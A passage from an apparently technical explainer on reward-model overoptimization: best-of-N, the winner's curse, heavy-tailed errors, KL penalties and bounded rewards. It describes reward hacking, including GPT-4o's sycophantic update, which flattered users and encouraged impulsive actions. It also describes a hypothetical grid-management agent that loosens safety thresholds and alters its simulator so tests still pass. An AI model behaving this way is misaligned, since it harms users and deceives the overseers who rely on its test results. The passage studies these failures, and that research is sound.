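| Proxy, labels and method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion, consistent, best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy, best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy, best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
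| 4 billion, consistent, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The gains clearly grow much more slowly than the data, but it is less clear that they follow √log M in particular. For the smallest proxy, √log M and log M are statistically indistinguishable, though log M fits slightly better with noisy labels. For the two larger proxies, √log M fits better, significantly so when the labels are consistent. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a graph of √log M against log M is almost a straight line, so ten data points per setting can hardly distinguish them.

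The experiment has other limits. It used responses from only one base policy and no human preferences. The researchers calculated tilting by reweighting sampled responses instead of training a policy. They enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, from 2 to 1,000, so the results don't show what more comparisons on the same prompts would achieve. In the four prompts they inspected, the gold rewards were skewed towards low values rather than normally distributed, which makes the good fit more impressive but harder to attribute to the theory.

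Most importantly, they chose each N to maximize the gold reward. This shows how good a proxy's best result can be, but a developer without a gold model wouldn't know where to stop. This method also doesn't directly test the recommendation that K should grow with log(pM).

### Goblins in ChatGPT

Companies rarely publish what went wrong in training, but OpenAI has described two cases in some detail. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a verbal habit. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often, mostly in metaphors. The habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4, especially among users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT's output.

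Part of the reason was the personality's instruction, which asked for playful language. To look for another cause, OpenAI compared responses to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. One reward signal, designed to encourage the Nerdy style, favoured responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets examined. Developers had applied this reward only to the Nerdy personality, but as the words became more common there, they increased in nearly the same proportion in responses without that personality.

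OpenAI thinks the habit then reinforced itself. Responses from reinforcement learning became examples for later supervised training, so later models mentioned goblins more often from the start. The training examples for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then, so the company added an instruction against the habit to Codex, its coding tool.

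The case shows how training can turn a slight preference in a reward into a conspicuous habit, and how the habit can spread to prompts where the reward never applied. It isn't clear evidence of overoptimization in the strict sense, because OpenAI published no measure of quality at different levels of search pressure. Occasional mentions of goblins may have improved some responses. The 76.2% figure is also only a correlation, since responses that mentioned goblins were probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness.

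A harmless outcome like this seems typical so far. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) describe most published examples of reward hacking as benign. They also prove, in a model similar to that of Aouad and colleagues, that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective tends to cause a catastrophe, but that limiting its capability by the right amount leads to valuable outcomes.

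### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In the other, more serious case, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model much more eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

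The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI initially assessed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable responses. OpenAI's earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

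Standard evaluations looked good before release, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the formal release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model because users had reacted well. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

This resembles the flattering business-plan review, which is worthless but pleases the user and scores well. It also shows why a developer may miss such a problem. The user trial and the new reward measured much the same thing, whether people liked the responses at the time, so whatever the reward had encouraged was likely to do well in the trial.

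This case differs from the experiments of Gao and colleagues, who kept the proxy fixed and searched harder. OpenAI changed the proxy by adding a reward and shifting the balance between the existing ones, so a policy trained on the new combination might have been too agreeable even after a light search. OpenAI also changed the model's memory and training data at the same time, and it published no results for shorter training or a stronger KL penalty. As a result, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the new reward and how much from the strength of the search.

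## Why a harder search favours the reward model's mistakes

A reward model's scores can be right on average across the base model's responses and still be too high for the one that a search returns. A response gets the top score partly because it is good and partly because the reward model overrates it, so searching for high scores also favours large overestimates. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the item was worth.

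*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described the same effect in business decisions. The online article *Optimizer's curse* quotes their simplest example. Three options are all worth zero, and the estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that much.

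When the options really do differ, part of the winner's lead is genuine. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the rest. If true rewards and errors are independent and normally distributed, then:

expected error of the winner = (1 − h) × (standard deviation of the scores) × (expected maximum of N standard normal draws)

Here h is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true reward. If true rewards and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, then h is one half. The winner of best-of-16 scores 2.50 above the mean, of which 1.25 is true reward and 1.25 is error. With 1,000 samples, true reward and error each contribute 2.29. The overstatement grows with N, but so does the true reward. The winner's curse therefore explains why the proxy reward rises faster than the true reward, but a fall in true reward needs another cause.

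Good average accuracy doesn't prevent the winner's curse. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a straight-line model, fitted to a randomized experiment, predicts held-out outcomes accurately. Yet the treatment it ranks highest lies where the experiment had very little data, and none of the predicted benefit is real. A search over responses can fail in the same way, because the highest scores may go to responses unlike those the annotators compared.

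### The true reward at each score

Whether best-of-N gets worse depends on one curve. Let T(u) be the average true reward of the base model's responses at score quantile u, so that T(0.99) is how good responses really are when they outscore 99% of the others. Averaging T over the winner's quantile, which has density N × u^(N−1), gives:

mean true reward of the winner = integral from 0 to 1 of T(u) × N × u^(N−1) du

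Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) based their analysis of best-of-N in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* on this weighting, and Gui and colleagues worked out more of its consequences. As N grows, the weight shifts quickly towards the highest-scoring responses. With N = 64, half the weight is on roughly the top 1% of responses, so the reward model's behaviour on that 1% matters about as much as its behaviour on the other 99%.

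Gui and colleagues also calculated the effect of adding one more sample after the first N. The new sample matters only if it outscores the current winner. The chance that it moves the winner from below a given quantile u to above it is u^N × (1 − u), since the first N samples must all fall below u and the new one above it. In the business-plan example, T rises by 0.5 at u = 0.90, where ordinary reviews give way to excellent ones, and drops by 1 at u = 0.99, where the flattering ones begin. The extra sample therefore changes the mean true reward by 0.5 × 0.90^N × 0.10 − 1 × 0.99^N × 0.01. The peak at 17 samples was found from this same expression.

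Best-of-N can therefore get worse with more samples only if T falls somewhere, meaning that responses at some scores have a lower true reward on average than those scored just below them. If T rises throughout, extra samples never lower the mean true reward, however inaccurate the scores are. As the number of samples grows, the mean true reward approaches the value of T at the top of the score range.

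Gui and colleagues proved that, as the number of samples grows, the mean true reward from best-of-N can't change direction more often than T does. So if T has a single peak, a developer who could measure true reward could safely stop adding samples as soon as another one didn't raise the mean. Khalaf and colleagues state that the mean changes direction at most once for any bounded true reward, which is too strong. If one review in 10,000 is a second kind of excellent review that outscores even the flattering ones, the mean rises to 0.76 at 17 samples, falls to about 0.05 at 460 and climbs back to nearly 1 at 100,000.

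### What an extreme score reveals

Gui and colleagues studied a simple model in which the score is the true reward plus an error, the true reward is bounded, and errors follow the same distribution for good and bad responses. In this model, whether T falls near the top depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

Suppose half the base model's responses are good, with a true reward of 1, and half are bad, with a true reward of 0. A score of 10 means either a good response with an error of 9 or a bad one with an error of 10. If an error of 10 is far rarer than an error of 9, the response is almost certainly good. If the two errors are about equally rare, the response is about as likely to be bad as good. The table gives the share of good responses at three scores for three error distributions.

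| Distribution of the error | Score of 3 | Score of 10 | Score of 100 | Effect of more samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian (normal), standard deviation 1 | 92% | 99.99% | almost 100% | Continued improvement |
| Laplace (exponential on both sides), scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% | Improvement up to a plateau |
| Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 60% | 51% | Improvement, then a return to the base average |

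With Gaussian errors, each equal increase in the size of an error makes it rarer by a larger factor than the last, so a higher score is always better evidence that a response is good. Improvement is slow, though, because the top score among N responses grows only like the square root of log N.

With Laplace errors, each further step in the size of the error is rarer by the same factor, so beyond a certain score, a higher score is no better evidence that a response is good. The share of good responses then levels off at the value given by tilting the base model by the *true* reward, with β equal to the scale of the error. In the table, this tilt multiplies the weight of good responses by e, so their share levels off at e/(1 + e), or 73%.

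Student's t distribution is heavy-tailed, so the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. An error of 100 is then nearly as likely as an error of 99. The highest scores go to responses that happen to have enormous errors, and these responses are no better on average than a random draw.

Where the peak comes depends mostly on how heavy the tail is. With half the responses good and t-distributed errors, the best N was 5 for 1 degree of freedom, 11 for 3, and between 22 and 24 for 5. Tripling the size of the errors lowered these peaks but barely moved them. In simulations with up to 512 samples, Gui and colleagues found declines for the four heaviest tails they tried, whether the correlation between score and true reward was 0.5 or 0.95. They found no decline with 30 degrees of freedom, but the theory predicts one beyond 512 samples.

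### Errors that are largest on bad responses

Even Gaussian errors can ruin a search if they are larger for some kinds of response than for others. Suppose errors have a standard deviation of 1 on good responses and 2 on bad ones. A good response still outscores a bad one in 67% of pairs. Among responses with a score of 1, 69% are good, but this falls to 45% at a score of 3 and below 2% at a score of 5. Bad responses have a lower average score, but their scores are more spread out, so they make up most of the highest-scoring responses.

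Gui and colleagues proved that best-of-N then converges to the level of true reward at which the errors are most variable. If that level is low, a hard search does worse than a random draw. In their simulations with errors that grew as the true reward fell, best-of-N declined in four of six settings, and in one it fell below the base model's average. A reward model in one of the failing settings ordered 83% of pairs correctly, which would be a respectable benchmark score.

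This probably describes real reward models better than the assumption of independent errors does. A sound review of the business plan has limited room to be overrated, while a worthless one can be dull, incoherent or very flattering, and the reward model may score these quite differently.

### Defects that a small search can't reveal

Suppose two reward models lead to the same curve T except in the top fraction d of responses. The chance that any of N samples falls in that fraction is 1 − (1 − d)^N, so the mean true rewards of their winners can differ by at most that probability times the range of the true reward. If d is one in 10,000, the difference is at most about 1% of the range with 100 samples and 63% with 10,000. A defect in the top fraction d therefore has little effect on the winners' mean true reward until N approaches 1/d.

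If only one review in 10,000 were flattering, rather than one in 100, and excellent reviews replaced the others, best-of-64 would have a mean true reward of 0.99. A developer would then have good reason to be pleased with the reward model, but with 10,000 samples the mean would fall to 0.37.

No finite test can rule this out. Gui and colleagues showed that for any reward model tested with up to K samples, there is another whose results are almost identical up to K but later fall back to the base average. Mixing a tiny share of heavy-tailed errors into otherwise Gaussian ones is enough to cause the fall. A smaller share delays it but doesn't prevent it.

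### How often best-of-N gets worse in practice

Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks from the Preference Proxy Evaluations benchmark, for a total of 65 combinations. In 59 of them, the highest-scoring eighth of the answers were right at least as often as the answers overall. The six exceptions were all on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems.

Only one of the six reward models showed a clear rise and fall. With Eurus-RM-7B, the share of correct programs peaked at two samples and had dropped 5.9 points by 32. Three others lowered the share from the second sample onwards. Starling-7B and InternLM2-7B lost about 17 points each between one sample and 32, and Nemotron-340B, by far the largest model, lost 7.6. Counting only curves that rise before they fall would miss these three larger losses.

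In a further test with 256 answers to each mathematics problem, none of four reward models showed a clear decline when given both the question and the answer. One of them, Tulu-3 8B, did decline when given only the answer, losing 6 points between 4 and 256 answers. But it showed no significant decline when the input kept the usual chat format with a placeholder for the question, so the unfamiliar format may have mattered more than the missing question.

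Khalaf and colleagues trained very small reward models, with 44 million parameters, to imitate a larger gold model and scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs the gold reward rose and then fell, as in the overoptimization curves that Gao and colleagues measured.

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, found that simulated robots sometimes did worse with more candidates to choose from. At each decision, the control policy proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a simulator with deliberate errors chose among them. Over all 60 tasks, the share of runs completed safely rose from 43.8% with one candidate to 47.0% with 75, compared with 49.8% when the simulator was accurate. But on a task that involved handing over a can of soda, the share fell from 50% with five candidates to 10% with 75. The researchers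 picked out that task because it showed the effect, and they ran it only ten times per setting.

Their records of individual decisions are more convincing. In one analysis, they let the software choose only movements that the faulty simulator predicted to be safe. Unsafe choices still rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75 candidates, because each extra candidate gave the simulator another chance to make a mistake.

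These results are compatible. With 32 samples, best-of-N depends mostly on the top few percent of the score range, and Gui and colleagues tested published reward models. The experiments that found declines used weak or deliberately faulty scorers, far more samples, or both. Averages can also hide declines, as when the robots improved overall but failed more often at particular tasks. With a reasonably good reward model and a few dozen samples, a decline on checkable questions seems unusual outside programming, but these results are weak evidence about thousands of samples or questions with no checkable answer.

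### Why a KL penalty may not help

In training, developers usually rely on the KL penalty to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail completely if the base model's reward scores are heavy-tailed. However high the target for the average score and however small the KL limit, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit.

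The construction is simple. Choose a high score t and raise the probability of all responses above it to c/t, keeping everything else in proportion. These responses add at least about c to the mean score. The KL cost is roughly:

(c/t) × log( (c/t) / (base probability of a score above t) )

Suppose the base model's probability of a score above t is 1/t³. For t = 10,000, that is one response in a trillion. A policy that raises this probability to one in a thousand increases the mean score by more than 10, with a KL divergence from the base model of only 0.02 nats. A policy that achieves the same gain through scores above 1,000,000 needs a divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. If the tail were exponential, with a probability of e^(−t), the change at t = 10,000 would require about 10 nats.

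Such a policy writes almost exactly what the base model writes, except for an occasional response with an extremely high score. If those scores come from errors, the proxy reward can rise without limit while the true reward hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, though it is no worse than not searching. The tilting formula does not define a policy in this case, because the average of exp(reward/β) is infinite for every β.

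These policies exist, but training won't necessarily find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the reward and the KL divergence would keep growing, and the true reward might grow too. They are more pessimistic about a fixed cap on KL divergence, because a policy can raise its mean score by making rare, overrated responses more extreme and stay under the cap by letting its ordinary responses get worse.

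They also proved that if the errors are independent of the true reward and have a thin enough tail, weakening the penalty keeps raising the true reward. If the true reward has no upper bound, it rises without limit. An exponential tail isn't thin enough, because with Laplace errors of scale b, tilting has no solution once β falls to b.

To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat were approximately normal, as were the Pythia model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Because sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also used an optimization method to search for high-scoring token sequences. The search did not reveal a way to gain much reward while staying close to the base model.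 A policy that produced the best sequence from the search 1% of the time would move about 13 nats from the base model but gain less than 0.03 in reward.

This is fairly good evidence against extremely heavy tails in those two models, but not in general. A few tens of thousands of samples can't show how one-in-a-billion responses score, and the optimizer covered a tiny part of the space. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

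The measurements leave a puzzle, because light-tailed, independent errors shouldn't cause overoptimization, yet Gao and colleagues found it. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on the true reward, and they give an example. True rewards are normally distributed around 0, and the reward model is exact except on middling responses, with true rewards between −1 and 1, where its errors have a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero on every kind of response. At extreme scores, however, almost everything is a middling response with a large error, so a hard search ends with a mean true reward of no more than 1. Far better responses exist, and the reward model scores them perfectly. (OpenAI's reward models may also have had heavier tails than the open ones.)

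This kind of dependence seems the more likely explanation because it does not require an unusual distribution. It also means a light tail is not enough to make a KL penalty safe.

### The argument that a capable optimizer ends in catastrophe

So far, the worst result of a hard search has been a poor response. Marklund and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable AI system with a fixed objective tends to do something far worse. Their argument has six premises:

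1. The true reward and the proxy depend only on what happens in the world, not on how the system brings it about.
2. The designer fixes the proxy in advance, using a limited amount of information about the true reward.
3. The system understands its environment and finds the behaviour with the highest expected proxy reward.
4. Almost every outcome that a capable system could bring about is close to worthless, so pursuing an arbitrary goal competently is much worse than acting at random.
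5. The designer can't predict which outcomes the system will be able to reach, and any particular outcome is very unlikely to be among them.
6. The value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, and outcomes that are within reach are no better or worse than the rest.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the fourth premise with two robots. A humanoid robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes some arbitrary function of its camera images would rearrange the world to produce images that score highly. They therefore define catastrophe as performance below a threshold between these two cases.

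From these premises they derive how much information about the true reward the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe. It is at least:

(1/p) × KL(threshold ‖ value of pursuing an arbitrary goal)

The two values count as the probabilities of a yes-or-no event, and the second includes a small allowance for variation. p is the chance that a capable system could reach a given outcome. The factor 1/p appears because the outcome the proxy ranks first may be out of reach. The system then takes the next one on the ranking, so the proxy must be right on roughly 1/p outcomes in a row.

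With a threshold of 0.5 and a value of 0.001 for an arbitrary goal, the KL term is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. A comparison between two responses supplies at most one bit, so even a million comparisons would supply far too few. But a reward model starts from a language model trained on a vast amount of human writing, which contains information about what people value, so 4 billion bits is not obviously out of reach. Marklund and colleagues get much larger numbers by assuming that specifying one outcome takes terabytes and that the list would need millions or billions of outcomes.

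Their example is a coding agent that manages software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes increase both the proxy reward and the risk of a catastrophic blackout. A designer could forbid both tricks after seeing them, but they argue that there are too many others to list in advance.

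The weakest premise is that the value of one outcome is no evidence about the value of another. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and extend the proof to groups of outcomes that all have the same value. They argue that grouping barely reduces the required information, because similar outcomes should be reachable in the same circumstances. The result depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose a group contains a billion outcomes, each reachable one time in a billion. If they are all reachable together or not at all, the group is as hard to reach as a single outcome. If their chances are independent, at least one is reachable 63% of the time, and the required information shrinks by a factor of about 630 million. "The lights stay on" seems closer to the second kind of group, since a capable system has many ways to keep them on.

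The argument also concerns a fixed proxy. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a system could keep learning what people want as it acts, but they leave open how far this would help. They say the theory doesn't directly cover systems that, like language models, are trained for a limited time and then deployed without further training.

### Whether the argument applies to text responses

Marklund and colleagues say their results apply to any objective that current AI development produces, including reward models fitted to human choices. But several of their premises fail when the search is over responses that someone only reads.

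The clearest failure concerns the gap between acting at random and pursuing an arbitrary goal, which seems small for text. Random tokens are gibberish, and the response that maximizes an arbitrary function of text is almost certainly gibberish too. Neither is much worse than no answer. A follow-up paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), measures harm against what would happen if nobody deployed the system, and reserves "catastrophic" for undoing much of what human activity has achieved. By that standard, a robot that knocks over a vase is harmful but not catastrophic, as is a flattering review that leads someone to lose money on a bad business plan. A chatbot that gives the same bad advice to millions of people could do much more damage.

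A reward model for text also usually scores the response, not what happens after someone reads it. Best-of-N has no world model to plan with. It can only select from responses sampled from the base model, and it makes no response more than N times as likely as the base model does.

The information requirement is harder to assess. For a single prompt, a language model can write any response, so p is close to 1 and a few bits would be enough. Across all the prompts users might send, any given prompt-response pair is extremely rare, so the requirement becomes enormous again. Reward models work in practice because they generalize across prompts, which the sixth premise rules out.

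The premises fit much better when a response is an action. An agent may respond with a command that changes a database or a patch that goes into a power company's software, and its reward may depend on the results. Training can also teach the agent to plan for those results, which choosing among a few dozen samples can't do. The danger depends on what the text can do and how well the system can predict its effects, so a search that is harmless in a chat window could be dangerous with access to the grid, even with the same reward model.

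## What it means to treat the reward as bounded

The Bradley–Terry formula sets no maximum score. Many proofs about search assume a maximum anyway, and many training recipes impose one, in the hope that a reward with a limit will do less harm when it is wrong. Researchers describe four different things as bounded:

- a true reward that a proof assumes to lie between 0 and some maximum
- a reward model's score, after software has squashed or clipped it into a fixed range
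- a win rate, used as the objective in place of the score
- a target for the score, beyond which a higher score counts for nothing

These protect against different failures, and a result about one of them often doesn't carry over to the others.

### Assuming that the true reward has a maximum

If true rewards lie between 0 and R, a response that the policy writes once in a thousand times can change the mean true reward by at most R/1,000. By Pinsker's inequality, two policies with a KL divergence of d nats also differ in mean true reward by at most R × √(d/2). A policy 0.02 nats from the base model can therefore gain or lose at most R/10 in mean true reward. The heavy-tailed construction by Kwa and colleagues gained more than 10 points of proxy reward at that distance, which is possible only because their proxy had no maximum.

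If annotators choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, true rewards can't always be rescaled to run from 0 to 1, because the difference between two rewards determines how often one response beats the other. A difference of 1.0 corresponds to a 73% chance of winning, so with all true rewards between 0 and 1, no response could beat another more than 73% of the time. For a right answer to beat a wrong one 99.9% of the time, the maximum reward, R, must be at least 6.9. Theorists therefore usually leave R unspecified. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, for example, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) assume only that true rewards lie between 0 and some maximum of at least 1.

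Guarantees for learning from comparisons can get exponentially worse as the bound R grows. Suppose annotators compare new responses with a base-model response whose true reward is 0. A response with a true reward of 10 loses about once in 22,000 comparisons, and one with a true reward of 11 about once in 60,000. Finding out which of the two is better would take tens of thousands of comparisons. As Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, the error in an estimated reward is roughly the error in the estimated win probability divided by the slope of the sigmoid. For large reward differences, that slope shrinks like e^(−R). The guarantees for earlier methods that collect comparisons during training all required a number of comparisons that grows exponentially with R, and some researchers suspected this was unavoidable.

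Chen and colleagues proved that the number of comparisons need only grow polynomially with R. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, achieves this by training the policy in intervals. Within each interval, annotators compare the policy's responses with those of a fixed opponent, and the policy at the end of the interval becomes the next opponent. If annotators compare the two strong responses with each other, the better one wins 73% of the time, and a few dozen comparisons are enough to identify it. Once a policy is much better than its base model, comparisons between the two seem to be mostly wasted.

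### Scores that run to infinity and win rates that can't

Suppose annotators always prefer response A to response B. The loss for this pair, −log sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), is 0.0067 when the scores differ by 5 and 0.000045 when they differ by 10. It keeps falling as the gap widens and never reaches zero, so the best fit is an infinite gap. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that this makes the KL penalty ineffective, because the tilted policy gives B zero probability however large β is.

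Few real preferences are that one-sided, but small samples often are. If people prefer A 80% of the time, there is a 51% chance that A wins all three comparisons. Most preference datasets compare a pair only once, so one of the two responses always has a perfect record. Reward models don't fit the data perfectly, partly because developers regularize their training, so their scores stay finite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model to underfit.

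Their remedy is to maximize the win rate instead of the score. They write the objective in a general form:

objective = average of Ψ(probability that the response beats an opponent's response) − β × KL(policy ‖ base)

If the Bradley–Terry formula holds and Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), this is the usual objective for RLHF and DPO. On that scale, going from a 99% chance of winning to 99.9% counts slightly more than going from 50% to 90%. With Ψ(q) = q, the objective is simply the win rate, which can't exceed 1, and the step from 50% to 90% counts 44 times as much as the step from 99% to 99.9%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues call the resulting method IPO, for identity preference optimization. It trains directly on comparisons, as DPO does, but with a squared loss:

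loss = (log(policy(chosen)/base(chosen)) − log(policy(rejected)/base(rejected)) − 1/(2β))²

With β = 0.1, the loss is smallest when the two logarithms differ by exactly 5. At that point, the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's is 148 times what it was under the base model. A wider gap raises the loss, whereas DPO's loss would keep falling.

If the base model writes A and B equally often and A always wins, a model trained to the DPO optimum writes only A at any value of β. Under the IPO solution, the probability of A is 62% with β = 1 and 99.3% with β = 0.1, so β works as intended. Simulations with three responses, each pair compared once, showed the same difference. In the paper's four-response example, the two methods chose different winners. IPO's winner beat every other response 75% of the time, while DPO's beat one rival 99% of the time but usually lost to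 the other two. This is odd, because a Bradley–Terry fit to equally many comparisons of every pair ranks responses by their average win rate, which would also put IPO's winner first.

These examples are tiny, and in the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues with real summaries, IPO still overoptimized, at least with the smaller models.

In the business-plan example, suppose the review with the higher proxy score always wins and ties count as half. Against the base model, an ordinary review has a win rate of 0.45, an excellent one 0.945 and a flattering one 0.995. Tilting by these win rates with β = 0.1 gives 80% excellent reviews and 15% flattering ones, for a mean true reward of 0.83, compared with 0.73 when tilting by the scores. The result would be the same if the reward model gave flattering reviews a score of 1,000. But flattering reviews still have the highest win rate, and with β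 = 0.01 they make up 94% of the responses.

A win rate also depends on the opponent. Almost every decent response nearly always beats a weak opponent, so the objective hardly distinguishes between decent responses. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses the IPO objective partly because it separates the policy that supplies the opposing responses from the base model in the KL penalty, so that researchers can study the effect of each.

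*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) keeps a score but limits how far training can push it. The method treats the probability that A wins as uncertain and penalizes the reward model for moving far from a prior in which every probability is equally plausible. With a penalty of weight λ, the best prediction for a pair that A won is (1 + 1/λ)/(2 + 1/λ) instead of 1. A weight of 1 gives 67%, or a score gap of 0.69, and a weight of 0.1 gives 92%, or a gap of 2.4. The penalty keeps the gap finite for each training pair but doesn't set a maximum score, because gaps can add up along a chain of responses and the network can still give an extreme score to an unfamiliar text.

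### Squashing the score

A sigmoid maps every score into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the order, so best-of-N returns the same response. Training uses the sizes of the scores, so the sigmoid does affect it. When scores have a fixed range, Z, an average of exp(reward/β), can't be smaller than the value of exp(reward/β) at the lowest score. Tilting therefore makes no response more than exp(range/β) times as likely as it was under the base model, and the KL divergence can't exceed range/β nats.

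The protection this gives depends on how rare the overrated responses are. With a range of 1 and β = 0.1, if the base model writes a badly overrated response once in a billion times, the tilted policy writes it at most once in 45,000. Squashing therefore rules out the heavy-tailed failures in which an extremely rare response dominates the average. But the base model writes flattering reviews once in a hundred times, so the tilted policy could still write them almost every time. The limit guarantees something about a kind of response with base probability p only if range/β is below log(1/p), which is 4.6 for the flattering reviews.

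### Preference as Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested squashing most directly. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), trains the policy on:

new reward = sigmoid(r(response) − r(reference response))

The reference response comes from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the new reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the response beats the reference. At the start of training the two scores are about equal, so the sigmoid is near its steepest. Raising the difference between them from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the reward, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.01. The researchers wanted this shape because they found that raising low scores was safer than raising high ones.

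They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass over about 33,000 examples and had DeepSeek-V3 compare the results with the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions. The win rates in the table adjust for length:

| Reward used in PPO | Win rate against the starting model | Average length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
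| Standardised by the running mean and standard deviation | 0.0% | 3,183 |
| Log-sigmoid (described below) | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Clipping probably failed because its limits moved with the running mean, so the ceiling rose with the policy's scores. A fixed ceiling did help. Lowering it reduced the proxy reward and raised the win rate, much as a stronger KL penalty did.

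The table compares the methods at the end of training, not at their best, and by then PPO on the unchanged score was far past its peak, with a win rate of 0.1%. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best policy reached during training. Its main benefit is that the policy stays good for longer, so the choice of when to stop matters less. In their experiments the shaped reward also levelled off while the win rate was still high, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop without any outside evaluation.

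The limit on probability ratios can't explain the result, because with a KL coefficient of 0.005, a reward between 0 and 1 still allows a ratio of up to e^200. Fu and colleagues attribute the benefit mostly to PPO's value model, which has to predict the rewards and does so badly when they become very large. Consistent with this, PAR made less difference with GRPO, which has no value model. Another reason may be that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. In a group of five, even an extremely high score gives an advantage of at most 2, so the effect of outliers is already limited. The division also magnifies small differences between nearly saturated rewards, which undoes much of the squashing.

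In a second set of experiments, on a dialogue dataset, Fu and colleagues compared PAR with the unchanged score on four base models. With PPO on the unchanged score, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma2's win rate fell to zero after about 2,600 steps, and Llama 3.1 8B also collapsed. With PAR, Gemma2 remained stable and Llama's win rate stayed above 60%. Qwen3-4B didn't collapse with either reward. DPO, which needs no reward shaping, did well on this kind of data. GPT-5-nano judged the responses. As a check, two of the researchers compared 200 pairs themselves. They preferred the PAR-trained policy's responses in 70% and 71.5% of pairs, close to the judge's 68.5%.

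### The log-sigmoid reward

An earlier method uses the logarithm of the same probability. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) derive it from a definition of what training should achieve. They call a response good if annotators would prefer it to a reference, and the aim is to sample from the base model's responses given that they are good. This means multiplying each response's base probability by its probability of being good. Since tilting multiplies by exp(reward/β), with β = 1 the right reward is:

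new reward = log sigmoid(r(response) − r(reference))

The log-sigmoid of the score difference between a response and the reference is almost a straight line when the response is much worse, and it flattens towards 0 when the response is much better, so it is bounded above but not below. Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. With β = 1, tilting by the raw scores raises the second response's probability relative to the first by a factor of 10, while tilting by the log-sigmoid raises it by a factor of only 1.01. The smaller factor is easier to defend, because a reward model probably can't distinguish such responses reliably.

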